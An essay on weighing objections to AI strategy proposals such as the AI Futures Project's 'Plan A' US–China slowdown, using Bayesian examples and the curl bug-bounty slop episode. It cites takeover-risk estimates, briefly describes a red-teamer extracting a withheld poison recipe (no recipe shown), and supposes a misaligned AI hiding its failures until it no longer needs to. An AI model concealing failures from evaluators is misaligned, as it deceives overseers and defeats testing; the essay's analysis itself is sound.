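# Telling decisive objections from cheap ones in AI strategy

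## What makes an objection to an AI strategy decisive, and what makes one cheap?

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and funders should do about advanced AI. Much of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A strategy proposal recommends what some of those actors should do. It can be a single policy, such as a duty to report large training runs, or a complete plan covering more than a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a large proposal in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to check that everyone complies.

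AI strategy proposals attract more objections than anyone can examine, so readers have to choose which to look into. An objection is a stated reason to reject a proposal, change it or trust it less. Two properties help readers choose, and they are easy to confuse. An objection is *cheap* if it takes little effort to make and somebody would probably have made it whether or not the proposal was good. A cheap objection may still be true. An objection is *decisive* if, were it true, it would change which of the available options one should choose. Those options always include the *default*, which is what would happen if nobody adopted the proposal.

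### AI 2040: Plan A and its alternatives

In July 2026 AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, published a much more detailed proposal called *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story about a course of action called Plan A, which its six authors present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US president offers China a deal in 2029, and China accepts. Both governments declare their AI chips, suspend new training runs and inspect each other's data centres. Without the deal, AI companies would have built superintelligence in 2030.

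Research resumes in 2030 on four principles: buy time, make AI research almost fully public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, explains them in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). To keep progress reversible, each side builds its new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, and would destroy them if the deal collapsed. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and the governments pause it there while researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. The move to superintelligence begins in 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

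The authors also sketch the other courses open to the United States. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how most of these would turn out if someone attempted them from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates alongside the authors' odds that each course will happen.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
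|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified US–China slowdown with public research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys some time, without sabotage | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
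| S | Governments halt frontier AI for at least a few years | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

These numbers are rough. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in their precision, though he is confident that Plan A beats B, C and D. Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese consulting firm, is a second-hand source and had to correct several figures from the first version of his article. Estimates of the odds of adoption vary by source. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and Kokotajlo had already changed his own estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare.

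Plan S has no score, but the AI Futures Project authors take it seriously, and one of them told a reader that it might even be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within about a decade. All five authors who gave odds gave Plan D the highest, so the race is the largest part of what they expect by default.

### The world runs once

A red-teamer is someone who attacks an AI model to find its failures. Suppose she gets a model to write out a working recipe for a poison that its developer had trained it to withhold. She has the prompt and the output. A colleague can repeat the attempt the same afternoon, and nobody has to assess her reasoning to see that the model failed. (This only works in one direction. As Kokotajlo points out, a misaligned AI might hide its failures until it no longer needs to, so a model that survives the attack may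 still be dangerous.)

A critic of a plan has nothing like that recipe. She has an argument, and someone must judge whether it is any good.

The outcome of an AI strategy mostly won't show whether the objections to it were decisive. If Lifland's estimates are right, AIs seize control in 28 of 100 worlds that attempt Plan A, and in 75 of 100 that race. If our world adopted Plan A and then lost control, people would call the plan refuted, but Lifland expects that outcome more than a quarter of the time, and adopting the plan could still have been the right decision. Coming through a race unharmed would prove equally little about the decision to race. Officials at the UK Government Office for Science, in the foreword to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), call it highly uncertain both how the AI transformation will unfold and what anyone can do to shape it. We will see only one outcome, which isn't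 enough to tell how much of it was due to the strategy.

The AI Futures Project offers "scenario scrutiny" as a substitute for a test. You write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds, and look for the place where the story stops making sense. The project claims that most AI policy proposals fail this scrutiny. The method does seem good for finding missing steps, such as a treaty with no account of why the second country would sign. It's less useful for settling disagreements, because someone still has to decide what counts as plausible, and a critic who finds a step unbelievable still has to argue the point.

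Some parts of a plan can be shown to fail, though. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) describes monitoring equipment that would let each country see what the other's data centres are doing, and estimates that it is one or two years from ready. Engineers can build a prototype and invite people to defeat it. Anyone who succeeds will, like the red-teamer, have demonstrated the failure. Nobody can test a claim about what Beijing would accept in 2029 this way.

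### What the objection cost, and what follows from it

Whether an objection is cheap depends on how it came to be made. This matters because the mere fact that someone objected is evidence about the proposal, but it is almost no evidence if the objection is cheap.

Suppose you initially think a plan is as likely to be flawed as sound. If critics would raise a certain complaint against 95 of every 100 flawed plans and 90 of every 100 sound ones, hearing it should raise your probability of a flaw from 50% to 95/(95+90), or about 51%. If they would raise a different complaint against 60 of every 100 flawed plans but only 5 of every 100 sound ones, hearing that one should raise it from 50% to 60/(60+5), or about 92%. These invented figures cover only what you learn from the fact that a complaint was raised. You may learn much more by examining the content of either complaint.

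The two halves of the definition usually go together, but an objection can meet one without the other. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed a footnote in which world GDP grows by "200x orders of magnitude", and wrote that this can't be right. The comment took a minute to write, but it isn't cheap, because nobody would have written it if the footnote had been correct. Now suppose a trade association commissions a two-hundred-page study against every AI bill that reaches a committee. Each study is expensive, but you learn almost nothing about a bill from the fact that one exists. How much you learn depends on the second half of the definition, whether the objection would have been made anyway. Effort is a clue to that, since people rarely spend months producing an objection they could have had without the work.

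An objection is decisive if, supposing it is true, it should change which option you choose. You can judge this before you know whether the objection is true. With a long list of objections, it makes sense to do this first, because you don't need to investigate a claim that wouldn't change your choice. The options include amended versions of the proposal, so an objection that should make you prefer an amended version is decisive even if most of the plan stays the same.

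Since the properties are separate, all four combinations occur.

The objection "Superintelligence is not coming any time soon" is both cheap and decisive. It takes one sentence, and a sceptic will raise it against any proposal that rests on superintelligence, however well designed. If it is true, there is no reason to accept a costly slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it the loudest objection to the plan and in some ways the best, though he thinks it is false. He also says that anyone who believes it should oppose the plan and say so plainly. Alexander, who helped write the plan, similarly concedes that if the world is on track for nothing more than a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything and none of it matters much.

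Whether the objection that superintelligence isn't coming soon is decisive depends on what "soon" means. If a sceptic expects it in 2034 instead of 2030, nearly the whole case for a slowdown still stands, and negotiators have four more years. The case fails if superintelligence isn't coming this century. Only this stronger claim is decisive, but a sceptic who just says "not soon" could mean either. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Someone with that forecast will think the stronger claim is false, but should still agree that it would settle the question if it were true.

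For a cheap objection that isn't decisive, consider the remark that diplomats would spend years arguing over the definitions in the international agreement. They probably would. People say this about every treaty, and those who fear extinction would still take a slow and quarrelsome treaty over none. (If the arguing would outlast the time available, that is a different objection and a much better one.)

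Objections that take a lot of work to make may or may not be decisive, too. The agreement limits training by setting thresholds on the total computation in a run. Suppose an engineer works for a year and demonstrates that a developer can split a dangerous run into pieces, each under the threshold, and lose almost no performance. She couldn't have shown this if it were false. If the drafters can neither detect the pieces nor lower the threshold, the agreement's main limit no longer works, and governments should choose something else. An economist might work just as long and find that tracking the chips would cost three times what the drafters budgeted, say 1.5% of the price of a data centre instead of 0.5%. That work is careful and useful, and the drafters should correct the figure, but hardly anyone who wanted the agreement at the lower price would give it up at the higher one.

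### Five things an objection can deny

It also helps to ask which part of the case an objection targets: the goal, the diagnosis, the feasibility of the proposal, its side effects, or the claim that nothing better is available.

An objection to the *goal* rejects what the proposal is for. The international agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence from arriving before people can develop it safely. Someone might object that patients with incurable diseases have a claim on the fastest possible progress, even at considerable risk to everyone else. Better chip tracking won't persuade that person, because the disagreement is about values, or about how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit.

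The *diagnosis* is the account of what goes wrong by default, and why. "Superintelligence is not coming soon" is an objection to the diagnosis, because it means the default is much safer than the proposers believe. An objection to the diagnosis applies to every proposal built on it. Mowshowitz therefore tells the sceptics to oppose Plan A "or anything like Plan A", which includes the shutdown and the sabotage campaign. The same objection can be decisive for a legislator choosing between a slowdown and ordinary product regulation, but useless to someone who has already ruled out everything except A and S. Whether an objection is decisive depends on which options are being compared, and people who forget to state them tend to talk past each other.

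*Feasibility* covers both whether anyone would adopt the proposal and whether it would work if they did. The AI Futures Project estimates these separately, giving Plan A at most a 15% chance of happening and, if adopted, a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover. Evidence that governments won't adopt a plan matters to a funder deciding which campaign to support. It matters much less to a president who could adopt the plan herself and needs to know whether it would work.

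*Side effects* are a proposal's other effects, besides the intended one. A limit on AI research might stop medical work that depends on it. The international agreement would preserve access to current, beneficial AI applications, which is meant to address one such worry in advance. This is a *patch*, a change to a proposal that removes an objection and keeps most of the benefit. Side effects are easier to patch than the other targets because the thing people object to is often not what makes the proposal work. Where no patch exists, whether the objection is decisive depends on how large the harm is compared with what the proposal would gain over the default.

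Finally, an objection can target the claim that *no better option* is available. The AI Futures Project makes this kind of objection to Plan S. It argues that alignment researchers have less to work with while governments freeze AI capabilities, so if the shutdown collapsed, the world would return to racing with less safety work done than under Plan A. Anyone who makes this kind of objection has to name an alternative and defend it.

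Critics who aim at the other four targets can skip that step and just point to a fault, but every option has faults, including the default. Alexander asks opponents of Plan A to take the step anyway, by thinking hard about what they expect the government to do instead once an AI crisis is evident, and whether that would serve their interests better.

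## Why does it cost less to raise an objection than to assess one?

A critic can object to Plan A in three words: "China would cheat." Assessing that objection may take days, with much of that time spent working out what the objection is.

The assessor first has to ask how China would cheat. Its government might leave some chips out of its declaration, or it might declare them all and secretly use them to train a forbidden model. These need different answers, and the critic may not have either in mind. If the assessor settles on undeclared chips, she needs to know how many China could hide. Suppose it's 5% of the stock (an invented figure). If the speed of research were proportional to the number of chips, the hidden project would need twenty years to do what the full stock could do in one, and the cheating would hardly matter. But it probably isn't proportional, since researchers also learn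 to get more out of the same chips, so she needs evidence about that too. Then she has to estimate how soon inspectors would notice and what the United States would do about it. Finally, she has to compare the result with the default, in which no agreement restricts China's research.

The objection works only if the hidden project would be large and secret enough to leave the world worse off than an open race would. The critic didn't have to write down a model in which that is true, or even have one. The assessor has to build one, and if the critic doesn't recognise it, he can tell her she missed the point.

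There's also a logical reason for the difference. "There is a way to cheat" is true if even one way exists, so to refute it, the assessor has to rule out every way. Ruling out nine doesn't answer someone who suspects a tenth. If the critic describes a specific way to cheat, the assessor only has to check whether that one would succeed.

### Fifty objections in fifty minutes

Suppose critics post 50 objections to a proposal and spend one minute on each, or 50 minutes in total. If each objection takes two hours to answer, answering them all takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. That is 120 times as long as the critics spent.

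I made-up ratio like this can mislead in both directions.

The total is too high if the objections overlap. If the fifty come down to ten distinct complaints, assessing them takes only 20 hours, and the author can link to the same ten answers for years. The total is too low if many of the objections are like "China would cheat". The work can be worth doing even if the ratio is bad. If two of the fifty turn out to be decisive, the assessor has spent 50 hours per decisive objection, which is very little for a plan meant to govern superintelligence. But a prominent proposal attracts far more than fifty objections, few people know it well enough to answer them, and those people have to spend the time before they know which objections are decisive.

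People often cite Brandolini's law, which says that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show what it left out.

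Brandolini's remark is an adage. He didn't measure anything, so "an order of magnitude" isn't a finding that the ratio is ten. The ratio can be much higher in individual cases. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, estimated that he spent three days checking a pandemic video that its maker had produced in 15 minutes, which is about 100 to 1 if he worked eight-hour days. But people remember and retell the extreme cases. The adage also assumes that the claim is bullshit, which someone assessing an objection doesn't yet know.

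### Why people post objections they haven't checked

Raising a careless objection takes little effort, but that doesn't explain why people want to do it. Robin Hanson, an economist who often proposes reforms, complains in *Common Useless Objections*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that most of the objections he hears don't help. He thinks people are so used to making quick, intuitive criticisms that they don't stop to ask whether those criticisms are much evidence against the proposal. A commenter on the post is less charitable, suggesting that many critics probably want to look smart or virtuous rather than help.

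A critic has little reason to check an objection before raising it. He gets credit for a sharp remark straight away, and if someone shows a week later that it was empty, few of the people who saw the remark will see the reply. An author who doesn't reply can look as if she has no answer.

The blogger titotal (2024) doubts that AI threatens human survival, but finds much of the criticism of that idea hostile or lazy. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal argues that this is because of who bothers to write it. If you think AI may well kill everyone, you have a strong reason to spend years making the case, and donors have a reason to pay you. If you think it won't, you read an article or two, find them unconvincing and move on. The sceptics who do write therefore tend to have some other motive, such as disliking the people involved, fearing their politics or enjoying the mockery. These motives make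 the criticism worse, since someone who is writing for laughs, for example, doesn't need to be fair.

titotal compares the sceptics to atheists, who don't go from door to door. A man who waited for them to call, and then judged atheism by the crude posts on the largest atheist forum he could find, would learn very little about whether God exists. Similarly, you can't tell who is right about AI by comparing the quality of the criticism on each side. This doesn't mean that the less motivated side is right. As titotal points out, the people who worried about the ozone layer were more motivated than those who shrugged, and they were correct.

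Larks, a commenter, doubts part of this, arguing that careful work on both sides comes from people who care about the truth and that paying a hostile critic wouldn't make her rigorous. That seems plausible, but it doesn't refute titotal's conclusion. Even if there are many careful sceptics, they may have something better to do, in which case the published criticism will be worse than what they could have written.

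In 2024, titotal could think of almost no organisation that worked on scepticism about AI risk, while AI safety had roughly half a billion dollars in funding. titotal expected companies to start paying for criticism once regulation threatened their profits. Plan A would suspend their new training runs, so it will probably attract some well-written criticism too, and the quality of the writing won't be much evidence that the criticism is right.

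### The curl bug bounty

Language models have made it easier to produce claims that someone else has to check. One software project has published figures on what has happened since.

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. Anyone can report a security flaw in it. Such a report is a lot like an objection to a plan, because someone claims that something is wrong and a few people who know the system have to find out whether it is. From 2019 the project paid for genuine reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 81 real vulnerabilities by July 2025, for which the project had paid over $90,000.

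Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to the scheme were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written by a language model. Only about 5% of all submissions had identified genuine vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in earlier years. Three or four people reviewed each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours, so each report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. With one genuine vulnerability in every twenty reports, the team was spending between 30 and 240 hours to find each one, and some of its members had only about three hours a week for curl.

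These figures cover only the work of assessing claims, since nobody timed how long reporters took to make them. They also don't show that AI caused the whole decline. Most of the invalid reports weren't recognisably AI-written, though Stenberg often suspected it.

Language models also made it harder to judge how much effort had gone into a report. A long, detailed one used to suggest that someone had worked on it. In *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025, Stenberg complained that AI almost always made reports longer than necessary, and mentioned one of 736 lines. The team had received nine reports that week. It confirmed one, and some of the others took substantial time to debunk.

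On 26 January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme would stop on 31 January. The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed rewards for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. Six months earlier, Stenberg had thought that many of the reporters sincerely believed they were helping, but the team has to do the same work in either case. He had also considered charging reporters a fee, refundable if their report was any good. This would have made careless claims expensive again, but it struck him as hostile for an open project.

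Report quality improved quickly. In mid-February, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that there were fewer reports but still some slop, and he thought it was too early to judge. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left when the bounty closed. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by late April slop was no longer a problem and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began.

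Better AI tools probably explain more of the change than the end of the rewards does. When Stenberg asked maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, many told him they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, but curl's decision to stop paying can't have improved the reports sent to the Linux kernel.

The maintainers got no rest when the reports improved. In the spring Stenberg was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spending almost all his working time on them. The team could no longer assume that a typical report was worthless, and for every genuine flaw it had to write a fix and publish an advisory as well as assess the report. In July it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could recover. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, by Stenberg's count, as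 many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025.

### When checking is the easy part

Some objections are hard to find and easy to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that you can't make a fifth power by adding fewer than five positive fifth powers. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries. Then, in 1966, a computer search found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

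Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a minute, without asking what the objector meant. An arithmetic error in a plan's budget is similarly easy to confirm, but it may also be easy to find.

In software, the equivalent of the counterexample is a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw on the maintainer's machine. Stenberg asks every reporter for one, because the team needs it and must write it if the reporter doesn't. On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported curl's worst vulnerability in years with a complete reproducer, and the team confirmed it within hours.

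A reproducer shows that something happens, but the team still has to decide whether it matters. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how the maintainers worked hard for days to reach a first verdict on them all. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the last had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the 45 were therefore true but much less important than the scanner had claimed, and objections to plans often fail the same way.

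AI has also made it easy to write reproducers, the scripts that trigger a reported bug. Stenberg remarks that they used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job and now take a prompt or two. That probably won't help much with AI strategy, because a language model can write a long argument that China would cheat but can't write a script that demonstrates it.

An objection can also take more work to raise than to assess. titotal says that an outsider who wants to write a good criticism of the case for AI risk has to learn the jargon, follow the current debates, and then spend dozens of hours on the article. The people the outsider is criticising may do this for a living and have a rebuttal ready. If that rebuttal is any good, answering the objection takes them far less work than raising it took the critic.

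It's harder to show that a design has no serious flaw than to show that it has one. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, is an example. Its designers could draw on decades of work in which cryptographers had learnt, often by breaking earlier ciphers, what attacks a good cipher must withstand. Designing AES itself was probably a small part of the total effort, counting that earlier work. Even now nobody has proved it secure, and it is trusted largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed.

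Judging a cipher can take a long time, even if it's easier than inventing a good one. It may be easier, since the inventor needs all the same knowledge and also has to produce a design, and it's certainly easier to recognise a working attack than to think of one.

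## How can you tell whether an objection would fit any plan?

How much you learn from the mere fact that someone raised an objection depends on how much more likely critics are to raise it against a bad plan than a good one. A plan is bad, in this sense, if it would leave the world worse off than the default. Suppose you initially think there's a 30% chance that a plan is bad.

Bayes' rule gives how much evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. If a plan has a 30% chance of being bad, the odds that it is bad are 3 to 7. When you hear an objection, you multiply those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, the chance that critics would raise it against a bad plan divided by the chance that they would raise it against a good one. Suppose critics warn about stifled innovation in response to 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so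 the odds become roughly 3.2 to 7 and the probability that the plan is bad rises from 30% to 31%. If critics raise a different objection against 40% of bad plans and 5% of good ones, the ratio is 8, the odds become 24 to 7, and the probability rises from 30% to 77%.

The table also shows what you should think if critics never raise the objection, and it includes a third objection that they raise more often against good plans than against bad ones. All the rates are invented.

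| Critics raise it against bad plans | Critics raise it against good plans | Chance the plan is bad if you hear it | Chance the plan is bad if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| 40% | 80% | 18% | 56% |

If nearly every plan attracts the innovation complaint and this one doesn't, the silence tells you more than the complaint would have. (Check first that anyone has read the plan.)

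The case in the bottom row can happen when a good plan would cost the critics money. A company has little reason to fight a rule it can ignore, so complaints about the burden may be more common when the rule would work. *If everyone makes the same criticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument about effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Its author often hears that they put numbers on too many uncertain things and almost never hears that they do it too little, and concludes that they probably do it too little. The author concedes that people who want more numbers may not be writing essays about it, which seems like a serious weakness in the argument.

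Ten independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 95/90, would raise the probability from 30% to 42%. But complaints about innovation, red tape and meddling officials usually come from the same critics with the same dislike of regulation, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

In the comments on *List of Fully General Counterarguments*, a LessWrong post, one commenter argues that you should move towards whatever they say, because you're likelier to hear them say it if it's true. This argument would support any claim. Someone replies that people who argue this way should provide real numbers. Both are right. You should move, but if you're 1.06 times as likely to hear the claim when it's true as when it's false, you should move by about one percentage point.

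You can't tell from any of this whether the objection is true. A lobbyist who opposes every AI bill may still have found a real gap in one of them, and you can read the bill to find out. An objection with a ratio of 8 can also turn out to be a misreading, and then your estimate should go most of the way back to 30%.

### Trying the objection on other plans

Nobody has a record of objections to past AI strategies, sorted by whether the strategy was good. You can still roughly estimate how often critics would raise an objection against good plans by trying it on plans its author didn't have in mind. You can replace the plan under discussion with another plan, and then with the default, and see whether the objection reads the same each time. If it does, and is just as strong, it can't help you choose among them.

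The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, which argues against leaving AI rules to the fifty states, makes a version of the objection that "regulation will drive development abroad". It warns that fragmented regulation might push AI development overseas, which would hurt the banks and pension funds that have bet on American AI. The article doesn't say how much development would move, which parts, or to which country.

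If you replace the state laws with one federal law, a licensing scheme, or a duty to report large training runs, the warning applies just as well. But it doesn't fit every plan. It makes little sense against a campaign to sabotage Chinese AI projects, and if the plan is a deal that China has signed, "abroad" has to mean some third country. So the objection, as it stands, might help you choose between domestic regulation and a different approach, but not between two domestic rules.

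The Stanford Review article has a reason to single out state laws, since complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. But the extra cost would have to be large enough to make a company leave. The article also points out that AI companies can't easily leave a state where they have invested in infrastructure they can't move. That should make them slow to leave the country as well.

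Applied to the default, the objection becomes "without new regulation, development will go abroad." Some of it will, because companies move for many reasons. An Armenian article, mitk.am's *Ինչո՞ւ է արհեստական բանականությունը մղձավանջ ԵՄ-ի համար* (the title asks why AI is a nightmare for the EU), describes founders leaving Europe for the United States because there's more venture capital and Silicon Valley is already full of AI companies, though many also blame European regulation. The article cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that in 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. This evidence gives the objection some support, but it doesn't show how many founders would have stayed if Europe had fewer rules, which is what the objection is about.

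One detail that would make the objection specific is which activity moves. A company can move its headquarters, its researchers or its training runs, and different rules affect each. If a law applies to every model sold in the United States, a company can't escape it by training in Toronto.

Another question is which country would gain. People often have China in mind. President Trump has argued that slowing AI would give China an edge, but *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an argument for the opposite, based on the claim that China's advances depend heavily on the pace of American progress. If they do, slowing the United States would also slow China. And a company hoping to escape regulation would not escape it in China, which already has an extensive framework for regulating AI risks, according to Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently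 calling for rules on AI*.

The third is how much more would move because of the plan. If a critic predicts that American companies will put 25% of their new training capacity abroad under a licensing rule, and they would have put 20% there without it, the rule adds five percentage points.

With all three, the objection might become: "Because of this licensing rule, American companies will build 25% of their new training capacity in the Gulf instead of 20%, and no inspector will ever see it." This objection no longer fits every plan. It looks false against a reporting duty, for example, because hardly anyone would build a data centre abroad to avoid filling in a form. An analyst could estimate the numbers, and the drafters could respond by applying the rule to American companies wherever they train, so the objection is worth an afternoon's work even if it turns out to be wrong.

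Complaints about innovation can also be specific. When leading AI companies called for safety measures in September 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reported critics' warnings that regulation could stifle innovation, which a critic could say about any rule. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (Reason, 2026) makes a narrower objection to a bill by Senator Josh Hawley. As the magazine describes it, developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about their most advanced models before release, and the department could nationalise the technology if it thought certain disasters were likely enough. Reason argues that fewer people will try to build a better model if the government may take it from them for being too good. That objection would not apply to a bill without the power to nationalise, so Hawley could answer it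 by deleting the power.

The substitution has to cover an objection's reasons as well as its wording, because a critic can put a plan's name and two of its figures into a complaint he would make about anything. An objection that sounds generic can also have a specific reason behind it. Someone who asks "wouldn't companies cheat?" may well mean that they would cheat more than they do now, and have a reason for thinking so. Asking what the critic means is usually quicker than guessing.

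### Four catalogues

You can also look the objection up. Several people have collected objections that critics make to almost everything, and if yours is on one of their lists, critics probably raise it against most good plans too.

The list on Overcoming Bias is the most practical. Robin Hanson gives 27 objections he considers useless and nine he considers useful, and several of the useful ones are improved versions of useless ones. Here are three paraphrased pairs, with invented examples about a rule requiring a licence for large training runs.

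| Useless | Useful | Example of the useful version |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal might lead to a problem that we also have now | The problem would clearly be larger under the proposal | Companies would hide more accidents than they do now, for fear of losing the licence |
| The supporting analysis makes assumptions that might be wrong | The proposal looks good only under an unusually narrow range of assumptions | If dangerous training takes half as many chips as the drafters think, most dangerous runs need no licence |
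| If this were a good idea, someone would have adopted it | People are unusually likely to have considered this one already, so we need to know why they didn't adopt it | Regulators have licensed drugs and reactors for decades, and considered doing the same for software |

Each useless version is true of nearly every proposal. The useful version compares the proposal with the status quo or with other proposals, which is why words like "unusually" matter. One of Hanson's useful objections, "I reject your goals", makes no such comparison. It would fit every plan with the same goals, but it is still a complete reason for someone who rejects those goals to turn this plan down.

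The economist Albert Hirschman found that critics had been making the same few objections to reform for two centuries. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which he later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), sorts them into three types. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will worsen what it is supposed to improve. *Futility* is the claim that it will change nothing that matters, and *jeopardy* is the claim that it will endanger an earlier achievement. A writer in The New York Review of Books calls these the standard objections to "any and all proposals for reform".

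"Regulation will drive development abroad" can be an objection about perversity, futility or jeopardy. If development moves to less careful companies, a rule meant to make AI safer makes it more dangerous, which is perversity. If equally careful companies build the same AI somewhere else, the rule is futile. If the main loss is America's lead in technology, the objection is about jeopardy. A critic should say which he means, because the first two can't both be the overall result. Hirschman notes that perversity and futility are hard to argue at the same time, so the two arguments usually come from different critics.

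Most of the lecture is about perversity. In 1833 Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote that England's Poor Laws, meant to relieve distress, had become its main cause. In 1984 Charles Murray wrote that Americans had tried to provide more for the poor and "produced more poor instead". Such critics got their way in England in 1834, when a new law required people who needed help to enter workhouses, which the authorities made unpleasant on purpose. The results were so bad that they discredited the argument for a long time.

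Hirschman thinks that perverse effects do happen, but much less often than people claim. A driver wearing a seat belt may take a few more risks, but it's unlikely that enough drivers will do so to increase deaths. Hirschman also went through the historical record of a 1936 Colombian land reform and became certain that it had done a good deal of good and that its critics had maligned it. According to most accounts, the reform had backfired because landowners evicted their tenants before the tenants could gain rights to the land.

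His general reason for expecting few perverse effects doesn't apply well to AI strategy. He argues that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they notice when something is backfiring and correct it. That's true of policies on benefits and seat belts, but a plan for managing the arrival of superintelligence may get only one attempt, and some of its mistakes may be impossible to correct. People will still claim far too often that a plan will backfire, but you have less reason to assume they're wrong when the claim is about a step nobody can undo.

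You also can't tell much from the politics of the person who uses these arguments. Hirschman calls them reactionary, while *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, a later academic reply, contends that they describe conservatism in general and that real reactionaries appeal to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. But Hirschman says in a footnote that any group out of power will use the same arguments against whatever the people in power are doing, so the dispute matters less here.

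LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* defines the term as an argument someone can use to discount any conclusion they dislike. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning. He used it in an essay that *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* dates to 4 April 2007. Yudkowsky had told an acquaintance about research finding that knowledgeable people are better at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time he said something the acquaintance disagreed with, the acquaintance accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

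The definition is about how a person uses the argument. Someone who consistently distrusted clever arguments would have to distrust those for his own views, and would end up believing very little. The acquaintance distrusted them only when he disagreed. So a third thing to substitute is a plan the critic supports. If he rejects a treaty because forecasts are unreliable, one can ask what he thinks of the forecast that his own preferred policy will work.

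"That's a fully general counterargument" can itself be a fully general counterargument, and the LessWrong list includes it. A commenter objects that the accusation only works if the other person really is using one. That's fair, but anyone who makes the accusation should be able to name another plan that the criticized objection would fit.

*The Thrusts and Parries of Policy Arguments* (Hirst, 2025) catalogues the objections that Scott Hirst, a law professor, kept hearing to his proposals for financial regulation. He begins with three that apply to nearly everything. The "ain't broke" attack is that the current system works well enough. "Partial framing" is that the analysis leaves out something important, such as how companies would adapt to a new rule. "Dollar in the street" is that if the idea were any good, someone would already have acted on it. Hirst names it after an economist who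 won't look down at a $20 bill because, if it were really there, someone would have picked it up.

Then Hirst works out what every policy proposal has to assume. For example, supporters of a duty to report large training runs assume that the government wants to know about dangerous runs but doesn't currently know about them, that companies would report them if the law required it, and that the government would then know what it needs to know. They also assume that the duty is possible and practical, that nothing else has to happen first, that there's no better way to get the information, and that the duty wouldn't do more harm elsewhere than it does good. A critic can attack any of these assumptions, which roughly match the five targets in the first section but are more finely divided.

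Hirst says that essentially every possible objection fits somewhere in this model. That makes it a good checklist for finding unexamined assumptions, but a bad way to tell whether an objection would fit any plan, since the strongest objections to a policy fit the model too. For example, one of its categories is "This would be impractical". Hirst thinks an objection of this kind gets stronger as the critic gives more specific and better supported reasons. You can tell whether it would fit any plan by checking whether those reasons apply to other plans.

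### General objections that should change your mind

Still, some objections fit every plan because they are true of every plan, and they may be among the most important things to know. Most ambitious plans go worse than expected, for example. You can also decline to invest in a perpetual motion machine without finding the fault in that particular machine.

In terms of Bayes' rule, a fact like that belongs in the probability you start from. If you thought there was a 30% chance that a plan was bad, and then learnt that 70% of comparable plans had been, you should start from something closer to 70%. From 70%, the objection that critics raise against 40% of bad plans and 5% of good ones would take you to 95%, instead of the 77% you would have reached from 30%. The fact about comparable plans makes far more difference to your estimate than the innovation complaint could.

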